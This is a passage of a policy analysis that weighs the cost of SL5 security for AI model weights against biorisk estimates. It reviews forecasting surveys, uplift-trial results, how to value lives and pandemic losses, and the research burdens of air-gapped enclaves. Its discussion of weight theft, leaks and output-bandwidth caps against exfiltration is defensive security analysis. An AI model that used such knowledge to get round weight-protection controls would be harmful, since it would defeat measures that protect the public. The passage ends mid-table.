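The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

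| Assumption | Median specialist's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The institute reports that the superforecasters' results were similar. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and 0.4% figures close together, but they belong to different scenarios. The safeguards lowered the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

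The model safeguards in the last row include both closed weights and protection against users who try to bypass a model's refusals. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies only if the weights stay with their developers. A theft followed by a leak would undo these safeguards and leave only the DNA screening, so based on these medians, a leak could add up to 0.85 percentage points of annual risk.

Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio compared OpenAI's o3 with the virologists and found that it had matched them by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI had probably also reached another listed capability, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

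This makes it hard to treat the 1.5% as the specialists' current estimate for 2028, even though o3 met the condition as written. When the institute later surveyed a different panel, the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The second panel may have been less worried from the start, or people may have thought less of the written test once a model had passed it.

### Predicting the Active Site trial

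The later panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. Before the results were known, each predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts with the results.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
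| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity specialists and then the virologists. Ten of the 15 most accurate respondents across 12 questions about the trial were superforecasters, and the other five were biosecurity specialists. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

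The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual share. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimated an improvement of about 1.3 times on the core tasks, with a wide margin of error. The virologists may therefore have been more accurate about how much AI adds, which is what matters for uplift.

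### Why the result moved risk estimates so little

The same respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

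Forecasts of how many novices could complete the whole process of making a virus fell much further than forecasts of an outbreak. Most of the risk forecasters had in mind apparently did not depend on novices, which is reasonable because "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks by states and trained scientists. A trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about any of those.

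Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk of an outbreak if the trial were repeated in 2026 and more novices succeeded. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and still 5% without it. It was 1.3% if half succeeded with AI, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did. These estimates lie close to a straight line, which gives a risk of about 0.2% when extended to zero. This rough extrapolation suggests that two-thirds of the 0.3% risk would remain even if no novice succeeded with AI.

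The trial tested models from mid-2025, but the question was about 2028, so a respondent could accept the result and still expect better models to help more. The trial could also easily have missed a moderate benefit. It was therefore sensible for respondents to lower their estimates only slightly.

The estimates are not fully consistent, however. Before the trial, the median estimates were 27% for novices' success rate with AI and 0.3% for the outbreak risk. When respondents were told to imagine a 25% success rate, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because different people may have supplied the medians and the imagined trial had a lower success rate without AI. But some respondents may have estimated the overall risk without working through what they believed about each step.

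In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022, specialists gave higher overall estimates of deaths from engineered diseases than superforecasters did, but the two groups roughly agreed about particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Williams, writing with the institute, similarly suggested that one or both groups had not connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the specialists had other routes in mind.

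After the trial, respondents expected little change soon. Their median forecast for a repeat with newer models was a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, but that range reflects only how closely their central guesses agreed. With about 77 novices in the AI group, chance alone could easily move the result by three percentage points. Respondents had also seen each other's answers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had answered separately.

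### How good these forecasters have been

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have been answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. As individuals, neither superforecasters nor specialists beat simple rules that predicted no change or continued the existing trend.

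Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no epidemic will be right every year until one occurs, so this kind of success is no reason to trust a low estimate.

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A government should therefore hesitate to prefer superforecasters' estimates on every question just because they came closest on the Active Site trial. The case for SL5 depends on when a model will be able to replace scarce experts, which is much more like the questions about AI progress that superforecasters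 got wrong.

Accuracy on these short-term questions was also almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term catastrophe. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about whether the danger was high or low, so relying on them would not settle the dispute.

Waiting for more results will not help much either. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the 2028 outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The record since 2001 barely helps show which estimate is more accurate, and another ten years without such an outbreak would favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.1.

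### The median and the mean

When answers differ this much, the result can depend more on which average is used than on who is asked. Suppose five forecasters put the annual risk at 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median and quartiles match those in the later survey, but their mean is about 1.3%, more than four times the median.

If the most worried forecaster had answered 2% instead of 5%, the mean would be about 0.7%, and if they had answered 20%, it would be about 4.3%. The median would stay at 0.3% in both cases.

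The survey's real mean must be at least slightly above its median of 0.3%. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or more and another quarter answered between 0.3% and 1%, so the mean cannot be much below 0.33%. The quartiles set no useful upper limit on the mean, because it could be much higher if the highest few answers were very large.

A government that regards every respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean, since the average of their probabilities is then its own probability. The median does not reflect how large the highest estimates are, and those estimates would justify expensive protection. But the mean can depend almost entirely on one person who misread the question or misplaced a decimal point. In the tournament, the median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual. This gives some support for using it, although most of the tournament's questions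 were less extreme than this one.

The best solution is to publish every answer anonymously and run the cost-benefit test with both the mean and the median. If SL5 passes with the mean but fails with the median, the decision depends on a few very worried respondents. Officials should then find out why they are so worried before spending $20 billion.

Righetti's simulations had a similar gap, but it arose within one person's model, whereas here it comes from disagreement between people. An analyst who used the median in both cases would underweight extreme possibilities twice.

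### For and against using the numbers

The main argument for using these estimates is that every decision implies a number anyway. In the earlier step-by-step example, an official who rejects the last step to SL5 on biological grounds is assuming that each theft it would stop has less than about a 1-in-460 chance of causing an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths. If the official states that figure instead of just calling the danger remote, other people have a specific claim to dispute.

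People who give numerical estimates can also see where they disagree and correct mistakes. In the post published by METR, Righetti notes that experts had strongly disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and that the trial gave them a baseline. This baseline is useful even though the estimates of outbreak risk hardly changed.

Comparisons between estimates in one survey are more useful than the estimates themselves. Someone who is too pessimistic will probably be too pessimistic both with and without safeguards, so part of the error cancels. The specialists' expectation that safeguards and screening would remove most of the added risk is therefore more useful than the 0.4% estimate. Even so, people asked about a frightening new capability may raise their estimates partly because they think a higher answer is expected.

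The obvious objection to using these estimates is false precision. A person who answers 0.3% rather than 0.1% may have little reason for the difference, but it triples the calculated benefit of security. Policy work nevertheless uses such answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, converted the tournament's forecasts into annual risks of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. On the specialists' forecasts, that annual risk would be 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than before 2030. Since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, that small rise means at least 136,000 more expected deaths a year.

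The tournament had only 14 specialists in biological risk. Eight of them were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. According to Williams, the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and the specialists were probably more worried than the field as a whole. Their median estimate of the chance that disease would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1%, while the superforecasters' was 0.012%, so the choice of panel can change the estimate by a factor of more than 80.

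Selection bias is less severe in the institute's 2025 study, since its 46 specialists included faculty from leading biology laboratories and 78% had doctorates. But some came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which people who doubt the danger have less reason to attend. A larger sample from the same places would give a more precise estimate of what those people believe, but it would not bring that estimate closer to the true risk.

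The surveys covered AI that people can use, not a copy held by a foreign state, so even a perfect panel would not have answered the question about SL5. The 2025 figures therefore don't properly fit the earlier theft example, in which SL5 prevented 0.8% of the harm from free access. If an analyst used them anyway, the calculation would start from the 1.2-percentage-point rise in the median forecast of the annual chance of an epidemic when AI matched the virologists. Multiplying that rise by 0.8% gives a reduction of about 1 in 10,000 in the annual chance, worth roughly $2.2 billion if the epidemic killed 2.5 million people.

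That is nearly three times the benefit calculated from Righetti's figures, but the result is meaningless. Anyone could pay to use o3 when it matched the virologists, so stealing a later model would add only the capabilities that public models lack. The survey also contains no estimate of how far above 100,000 the deaths would go, so the 2.5 million had to come from another source.

The estimates show that informed people take the danger seriously. They are good enough to justify measures that cost less than SL5, such as DNA screening and better trials, but not to justify SL5 itself or rule it out.

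### What a survey about theft would have to ask

A useful survey would break the route from theft to epidemic into precisely defined steps. It would specify the year, the model's abilities and the kind of state, and respondents would estimate the same risks under SL3, SL4 and SL5, so that only the security differed. Williams similarly recommended asking for estimates under different policies, because an overall forecast depends on each respondent's unstated guess about what governments will do.

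*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the record of a workshop, notes that few people know both AI and a particular field of risk. Because a virologist has no special insight into espionage and a counterintelligence officer cannot judge laboratory skill, different specialists should estimate different steps. Superforecasters should estimate every step for comparison.

| What to estimate | Who is best placed to judge |
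|---|---|
| Annual chance that the state copies the full weights at each security level | Counterintelligence and computer security specialists |
| Months until an open-weight model gives the same biological help | People who test AI models |
| Chance that the copy leaks in that time, and to whom | Specialists on that state and its intelligence services |
| Added chance of an epidemic while misusers have the copy, compared with the best open-weight model | Biologists and terrorism researchers |
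| Added chance of an epidemic from the state's own programme, by attack or accident | Historians of weapons programmes and intelligence analysts |
| Number of deaths, as a range | Epidemiologists |

The fifth row needs particular care because it could decide whether biological risk justifies SL5. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that states would want biological weapons, which are costly to develop and hard to aim. Others thought that a country without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent, or that technology might make them easier to aim. A survey should ask whether states would want such weapons separately from whether AI would make them possible, since new evidence on one question may not bear on the other.

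*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to collect the answers through a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see what others said and then revise. To reduce overconfidence, they assess each factor in four steps: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the extremes. The first-round answers should stay on record because the revised ones are no longer independent.

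Respondents should also estimate the overall chance of an epidemic directly. If someone's estimates for the separate steps multiply to 1 in 50,000 but their direct estimate is 1 in 500, researchers should ask why. The respondent may have left out a route or guessed the total without thinking about the steps. The panels so far seem to have had this problem.

Respondents could forecast questions that should have answers within a year or two, such as the result of the next uplift trial, how far open-weight models lag on SecureBio's biology index, or whether a team of professional attackers can copy dummy weights from an SL4 facility. Their scores would show whose judgement to trust on particular steps, though they would not prove who is right about epidemics.

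Secrecy would limit the survey. The 2022 tournament's organisers kept the questions about catastrophic disease out of the main discussion, in case written reasons revealed something dangerous. A panel on theft would need the same caution about biology, and the people who know most about foreign spying could not explain their answers in public. A government could run a second panel with access to secret evidence and publish only the range of its answers, but outsiders would have to take much of the result on trust.

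AI models could stand in for some of the missing experts, but they would be more useful for finding confusing questions before the real panel meets. Workshop participants were interested in simulated experts because human experts are scarce and expensive, and in some early results the simulated experts gave estimates close to those of real ones. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody has checked the human estimates against reality.

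As with a trial, the organisers should say in advance how they will interpret the result. The benchmark for the last step to SL5 is the 1-in-460 chance that a prevented theft would have caused an epidemic. If nearly everyone, including the specialists on state weapons programmes, answered below 1 in 10,000, supporters should stop relying on biology to justify that step. If most answered above 1 in 100 and gave reasons that survived questioning, sceptics should accept that the case for it is strong. Answers spread evenly from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 would leave the decision where it is now, but the separate estimates would show which step to investigate next.

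## How to value the harm of a pandemic

Even a perfect survey would supply only probabilities and numbers of deaths. To compare these with the cost of SL5, a government must also put a monetary value on each death, and decide which other losses to include and whether to count deaths abroad. The decision about deaths abroad alone can change the benefit 25-fold.

### The value of a statistical life

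Governments price a death using what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to cut their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Economists estimate the VSL from surveys and from behaviour, such as taking dangerous jobs for extra pay.

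The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) now values a statistical life at $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The US Department of Transportation's current figure is nearly identical, at $14.2 million (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021).

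Both values are well above the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used. In his main scenario, AI adds 12,000 deaths a year. Using the HHS value raises the annual harm from those deaths from about $105 billion to $169 billion. The online summary of Righetti's report gives fewer deaths, about 10,000, but a higher total of $120 billion, which implies $12 million per death.

In the earlier theft example, SL5 prevented 0.8% of those 12,000 deaths, or about 100 a year, and cost $3 billion a year. That is $30 million for each expected death prevented, about twice the HHS price. Preventing leaks to lone attackers therefore still doesn't justify the cost of SL5, though the gap is smaller than before.

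The value assigned to a death may also depend on how many years of life the person lost. HHS has a separate value for each year of life, $611,000 if the analyst discounts future years at 3%. On that basis, the death of someone who would otherwise have lived ten more years would count for a little over $5 million. The average death from a disease that mainly killed old people, as COVID-19 did, would then count for much less than one from a disease that killed young adults.

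Agencies can also decline to put a dollar value on lives. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (January 2026) reported that the EPA had stopped putting a dollar value on lives saved by limits on fine particles and ozone, and would consider only the cost to companies. A government that considered only the cost to companies when assessing model security would reject every level of it.

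### What a price per death leaves out

Many people who survive a pandemic lose their health, work or schooling. In *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*, the Harvard economists Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated what COVID-19 would cost the United States.

| Loss | How they estimated it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Gap between official forecasts for 2020–2030 made before and during the pandemic | $7.6 trillion |
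| Deaths | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each | $4.4 trillion |
| Lasting illness | A third of 3.2 million survivors of severe disease, each losing 35% of the value of a life | $2.6 trillion |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million adults at $20,000 each | $1.6 trillion |

Deaths make up only 27% of the total losses. The other losses come to about $19 million per death, so adding them to the HHS price gives about $33 million per death. At that price, the benefit of SL5 in the theft example would be $3.3 billion a year, slightly more than its $3 billion cost.

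That calculation favors SL5 because it applies American losses per death to deaths worldwide. It also assumes that the other losses rise in proportion to deaths, although a disease ten times as deadly could not destroy ten times as much output. It counts some losses twice, since part of what people pay to stay alive reflects their future earnings.

The estimate was made early in the pandemic and was based on an expected 625,000 deaths, but the United States went on to record over 1.2 million from COVID-19. At the value HHS now places on each death, those deaths alone would amount to about $17 trillion, more than the original estimate for all harms combined. The mental health figure is also unreliable because it comes from comparing two different surveys and attributing the whole difference to the pandemic.

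Cutler and Summers do not count lost schooling separately, though it can reduce a child's earnings long after 2030. They also leave out political damage, such as lasting distrust of health officials. A man-made pandemic could do more political damage than a natural one, especially if governments blamed each other for the theft that led to it. Nobody has a reliable monetary estimate of political damage, so an analyst should list it beside the total instead of inventing a figure.

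### Whose deaths count

A pandemic crosses borders, but the government that pays for SL5 answers to its own citizens. The table shows three ways to value the same 12,000 deaths. We assume that Americans suffer about 4% of them, based on their share of the world's population. The last column covers the state's own weapons programme, where SL5 would have to prevent an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people.

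| Deaths counted | Price per death | Value of 12,000 deaths | SL5's annual benefit from preventing leaks | Annual chance of an epidemic that SL5 would have to remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the US value | $14.1 million | $169 billion | $1.4 billion | 1 in 12,000 |
| Everyone, at values scaled to income | $3.76 million on average | $45 billion | $0.4 billion | 1 in 3,000 |
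| US residents only | $14.1 million | $6.8 billion | $0.06 billion | 1 in 470 |

The income-scaled price comes from *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the World Health Organization. The team divided the American value of a statistical life (VSL) by American income per person and got a ratio of 156. They applied that ratio to every country, so a country with half the income has half the VSL. Their figures are in international dollars, which adjust for local prices.

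Scaling to income makes sense when a poor country is spending its own money. If its government used the American price, it would buy safety that its citizens would give up for food or schools. The reasoning is much weaker when Americans pay, because a lower price then only means that the same money buys less protection for poor people. The evidence is also thin, and *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* notes that most of the research concerns rich countries. Pega and colleagues advise analysts to show separately who gains and who pays.

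Counting only harm to US residents follows from the idea that government spending should benefit the taxpayers who fund it. But the Biden administration also counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. As with emissions, much of the harm from a stolen American model would fall abroad. A government could reasonably publish both a domestic and a global total.

Cost sharing would narrow the gap. If each country contributed what the added safety was worth to its own residents, the contributions would add up to roughly the income-scaled total, more than six times what the United States would pay to protect its own residents. But some countries would probably let others pay, and few would want to fund a data centre that protects an American company's lead.

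### Fat tails

All these figures multiply an average death toll by a monetary value per death. The average can be hard to estimate because it depends on how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as its size grows. Enormous disasters barely affect the average if the chance falls quickly, but if it falls slowly, the distribution has a fat tail and a few very rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm.

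In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that people have too little data on the worst outcomes of climate change to rule out a fat tail. He concluded that if the harm from each further loss also grows without limit as people become poorer, the expected harm can be infinite, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. Any ceiling on the harm makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the ceiling chosen, which no data can determine.

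Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, apply a fat-tailed curve to biological attacks. On this curve, an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times less likely. If there were one attack a year and none could kill more than 100 million people, the curve would imply an average of about 20,000 deaths a year. If an attack could kill everyone, the average would be about 180,000, nine times as high.

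But the curve fits the record badly. It implies that every attack kills someone and that nearly a third kill ten or more people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only one of them, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone. If the curve describes only deadly attacks, both averages should be about 40 times lower.

Their other point about uncertainty is stronger. Suppose an analyst puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 90,000. Doubt about a very low estimate usually raises the overall chance, so a government should not treat weak evidence as a sign of safety.

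### Extinction and future generations

Some writers give special weight to a pandemic that would kill everyone, because it would also prevent all future lives. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suppose that ten billion people would otherwise be alive at any one time for the next 1.6 million years, which is how long an earlier human species survived. Extinction would then prevent 16 million billion years of life.

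They assumed that spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems up to international standards would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% of its existing level. Nobody knows that level, so they took estimates from three sources. The last column discounts the future by 5% a year, which gives distant generations almost no weight.

| Source of the extinction estimate | Chance in a century | Cost per year of life saved | The same, discounted |
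|---|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Risks of research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Fat-tailed curves for terrorism and war | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries often consider $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. If future generations are counted, the programme costs far less than that on every estimate. With discounting, the cost falls below $100,000 only on the survey's figures, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call subjective and unreliable. The assumed 1% reduction is also a guess, and it affects the result as much as the risk estimate does.

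Counting future generations would make SL5 extremely easy to justify. The next table shows how much a $30 billion measure would have to reduce the chance of human extinction to break even, if it had no other benefit.

| Lives counted | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| Present US residents, at the HHS price | 1 in 155,000 |
| Everyone alive, at income-scaled prices | 1 in 1 million |
| Everyone alive, at the HHS price | 1 in 3.8 million |
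| Future generations too, at $100,000 per year of life | 1 in 53 billion |

Nobody can tell whether SL5 would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 53 billion. Almost any security measure, or almost any measure that interfered with security research, might reduce it by that much.

### Whether ordinary analysis is enough

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no weight to future generations. They propose a $400 billion American programme over ten years, including vaccines, protective equipment, outbreak detection, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety.

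They assume that the programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the programme's cost.

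The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low threshold but do not derive from evidence about each measure. They also offer a check that does not depend on unprecedented disasters. If COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year to Americans. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, so that reduction would mean preventing a fifth of them.

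By the same reasoning, SL5 would be worth $3 billion a year to Americans if it cut the annual chance of another COVID-19 by about 1 in 5,300. In the theft example, SL5 saves about 100 lives a year by preventing leaks. This is equivalent to cutting the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, a twelfth as many as COVID-19, by only about 1 in 25,000. The argument therefore supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general, but it does not support SL5.

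Critics object that a good average return does not justify the last dollar spent. Suppose the first $200 billion of the programme brought $546 billion of benefits and the second $200 billion brought $100 billion. The whole programme would pass a cost-benefit test, but the government should fund only the first half. Smaller countries would also find the programme harder to justify. A country with a fifth of America's population and a fifth of its value of a statistical life (VSL) would get only a 25th of the benefit for its own citizens.

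Shulman and Thornley reply to part of this by saying that their inputs are cautious. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, and with a central VSL and a lower discount rate the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost. Some measures could therefore do much worse than average and still be worth their cost. This doesn't help the case for SL5, because SL5 is not in the programme and the step from SL4 to SL5 has to be worth its own cost.

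### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the observation that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In his main case, Jones assumes a one-time 1% chance, ten years from now, that AI kills everyone. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. When he ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, the average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

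These shares appear much too high, because the formula in the March 2025 draft seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years of spending. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and, in the model, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is about $40 million for each life saved, four times the value Jones places on a life. With all ten years of cost included, even the first dollar brings only about 40 cents of benefit in his main case, so the best amount to spend is zero.

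A larger risk or more effective measures would reverse that result. Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar reduces risk about 20 times as much as Jones assumes, which largely explains why their programme passes. Economists therefore need better evidence of what the spending would achieve more than they need a better estimate of the monetary value of a life. SL5 would cost only about 0.01% of American GDP a year, so even knowing the right total budget would not show whether it should include SL5.

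### Limits on tiny probabilities

Critics of reasoning from extreme outcomes say that it can justify any measure, however burdensome, that might slightly reduce the probability of a bad enough outcome. Shulman and Thornley similarly object that policies based on the value of future generations could require governments to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, which voters would not accept.

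A **bounded value** puts a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. If the ceiling is the death of everyone now alive, with each life valued at the HHS figure, SL5 must reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.8 million instead of 1 in 53 billion. This reduction is about 14,000 times larger, but still very small. A lower ceiling would raise the required reduction further, but it would also treat a pandemic that killed everyone as no worse than one whose harm only just reached the ceiling.

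Another proposal is to **ignore probabilities below a threshold**, such as one in a million. SL5 would then get no credit for reducing extinction risk unless it reduced that risk by at least one in a million. The threshold does not affect the ordinary case for SL5, which concerns more likely epidemics. By itself, it is also too weak a limit on claims about future generations, because a reduction of exactly one in a million would still justify spending $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual output.

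People can also manipulate a threshold by dividing a risk into smaller ones. A hundred measures might each remove a one-in-ten-million chance of the same disaster, but a government that judged each one separately would reject them all. It should instead apply the threshold to the whole risk and then ask which measures reduce it most cheaply.

**Comparing a measure with other catastrophe spending** gives the most useful limit, because it doesn't require putting a price on extinction or agreeing on how to value future people. To match the assumed return on Shulman and Thornley's programme, a $30 billion measure would have to reduce the ten-year chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by about 1 in 13,000.

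Spending on protecting model weights is harder to justify when compared with cheaper ways to reduce pandemic harm. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, the article that the 2020 appendix supports, Cutler and Summers estimated that more testing and contact tracing could bring benefits at least 30 times their cost. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and prevent at least 20% of pandemics.

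That is about what SL5 costs each year in the example. At the earlier average of 300,000 deaths a year from pandemics like COVID-19, preventing a fifth of them saves 60,000 lives a year, compared with about 100 from preventing leaks. The World Bank estimate is old and may be very optimistic, but even if the true benefit were 100 times smaller, the health systems would still save about six times as many lives as preventing leaks. To save 60,000 lives a year by keeping a model out of a state's weapons programme, SL5 would have to remove a 2.4% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people.

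## What state-grade security costs in money, research speed and independence

The $3 billion a year in the earlier theft example pays for building and running an SL5 facility. It leaves out the research that strict security would slow and the independence a developer would lose by relying on a government for help.

The most detailed public list of what SL5 involves is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025. The draft gives no prices. It covers only measures that a developer would have to plan years ahead, so the complete list would be longer.

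### What daily research would lose

The draft puts the development, training and internal use of a protected model on a network with no internet connection. A researcher on that network could not look up a paper online or install a new software package. Data from outside would wait in a separate staging area while automated tools checked it for hidden attacks, and people would review whatever the tools flagged.

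Customers could not reach the model over the internet either, which may be the largest loss. AI Frontiers quotes Nevo as saying that nobody can connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract its weights. Isolation suits a model used mainly for its developer's own research, which is the Task Force's main concern. It is much less suitable for a model with dangerous skill in biology, because universities, hospitals and drug companies would want to use that skill. They would have to work inside a secure site, use a weaker model or go without.

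Within the isolated network, the systems that read the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility. Nobody could write and run code interactively in an enclave, because every program would first need testing and a cryptographic signature. This would be hardest on people who study a model's internal workings, including many safety researchers, because they often run a short test, look at the result and then write the next one. A researcher who can run 48 ten-minute tests in an eight-hour day could run only about seven if approval added an hour to each.

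Hardware would also cap how much data could leave an enclave, including the model's answers to researchers outside it. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the developer wants copying them to take at least a year. The cap is then about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens of text. If each AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, the enclave can serve about 320 agents at once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave. If that reasoning makes up 90% of the text, the same cap allows about 3,200 agents. But a thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could copy them in three months, so a cautious developer might set the cap lower.

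The cap creates a bigger problem for training runs spread over several sites, which have to exchange huge updates. Any data above the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives, and the draft says this may make distributed training infeasible. It offers one speculative alternative, which is to exchange updates once a day. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges, so developers would probably have to redesign their training methods or do the whole run at one site.

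The buildings would follow the rules American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secrets. They would have sealed and soundproofed walls, shielding against radio signals, and generally no windows. Staff could not bring in phones or hold video calls.

It is unclear how many people would work this way. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most laboratory staff would not need such rooms, because most of their work does not require reading the full weights. The later draft appears stricter, since it places every system with network access to a protected model inside these rooms, even if the system cannot read the weights. A researcher who only used the model as an assistant would therefore have to work in one.

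That researcher would also need the highest of five vetting levels or a constant escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The developer would repeat the vetting every 13 to 18 months. People at the higher levels would have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept limits on their work after leaving. Some would probably refuse. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

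Last, SL5 calls for hardware that nobody yet sells, namely AI chips that keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the host computer or tampers with the chip itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and chip makers do not generally promise that their chips will resist physical attack. New features have to enter a chip's design years before it goes on sale, so a developer that insisted on these protections might have to wait for a later generation while its rivals bought the current one.

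### The price of the facilities

Nevo estimated in 2025 that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. This is still the best public figure for construction, but he did not break it down.

The industry could afford SL5. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. A $20 billion SL5 facility would equal less than 3% of that, and a $50 billion one about 7%. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites projections that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could pass a trillion dollars by 2027. Being affordable to the industry does not make SL5 a good purchase, and the same bill could ruin a smaller developer.

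A more useful comparison would separate the cost of security from the cost of a data centre. The table sorts the main measures by when a developer would pay for them, and lists what that developer would need even without SL5.

| Part of SL5 | Mostly paid once | Paid repeatedly | Needed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
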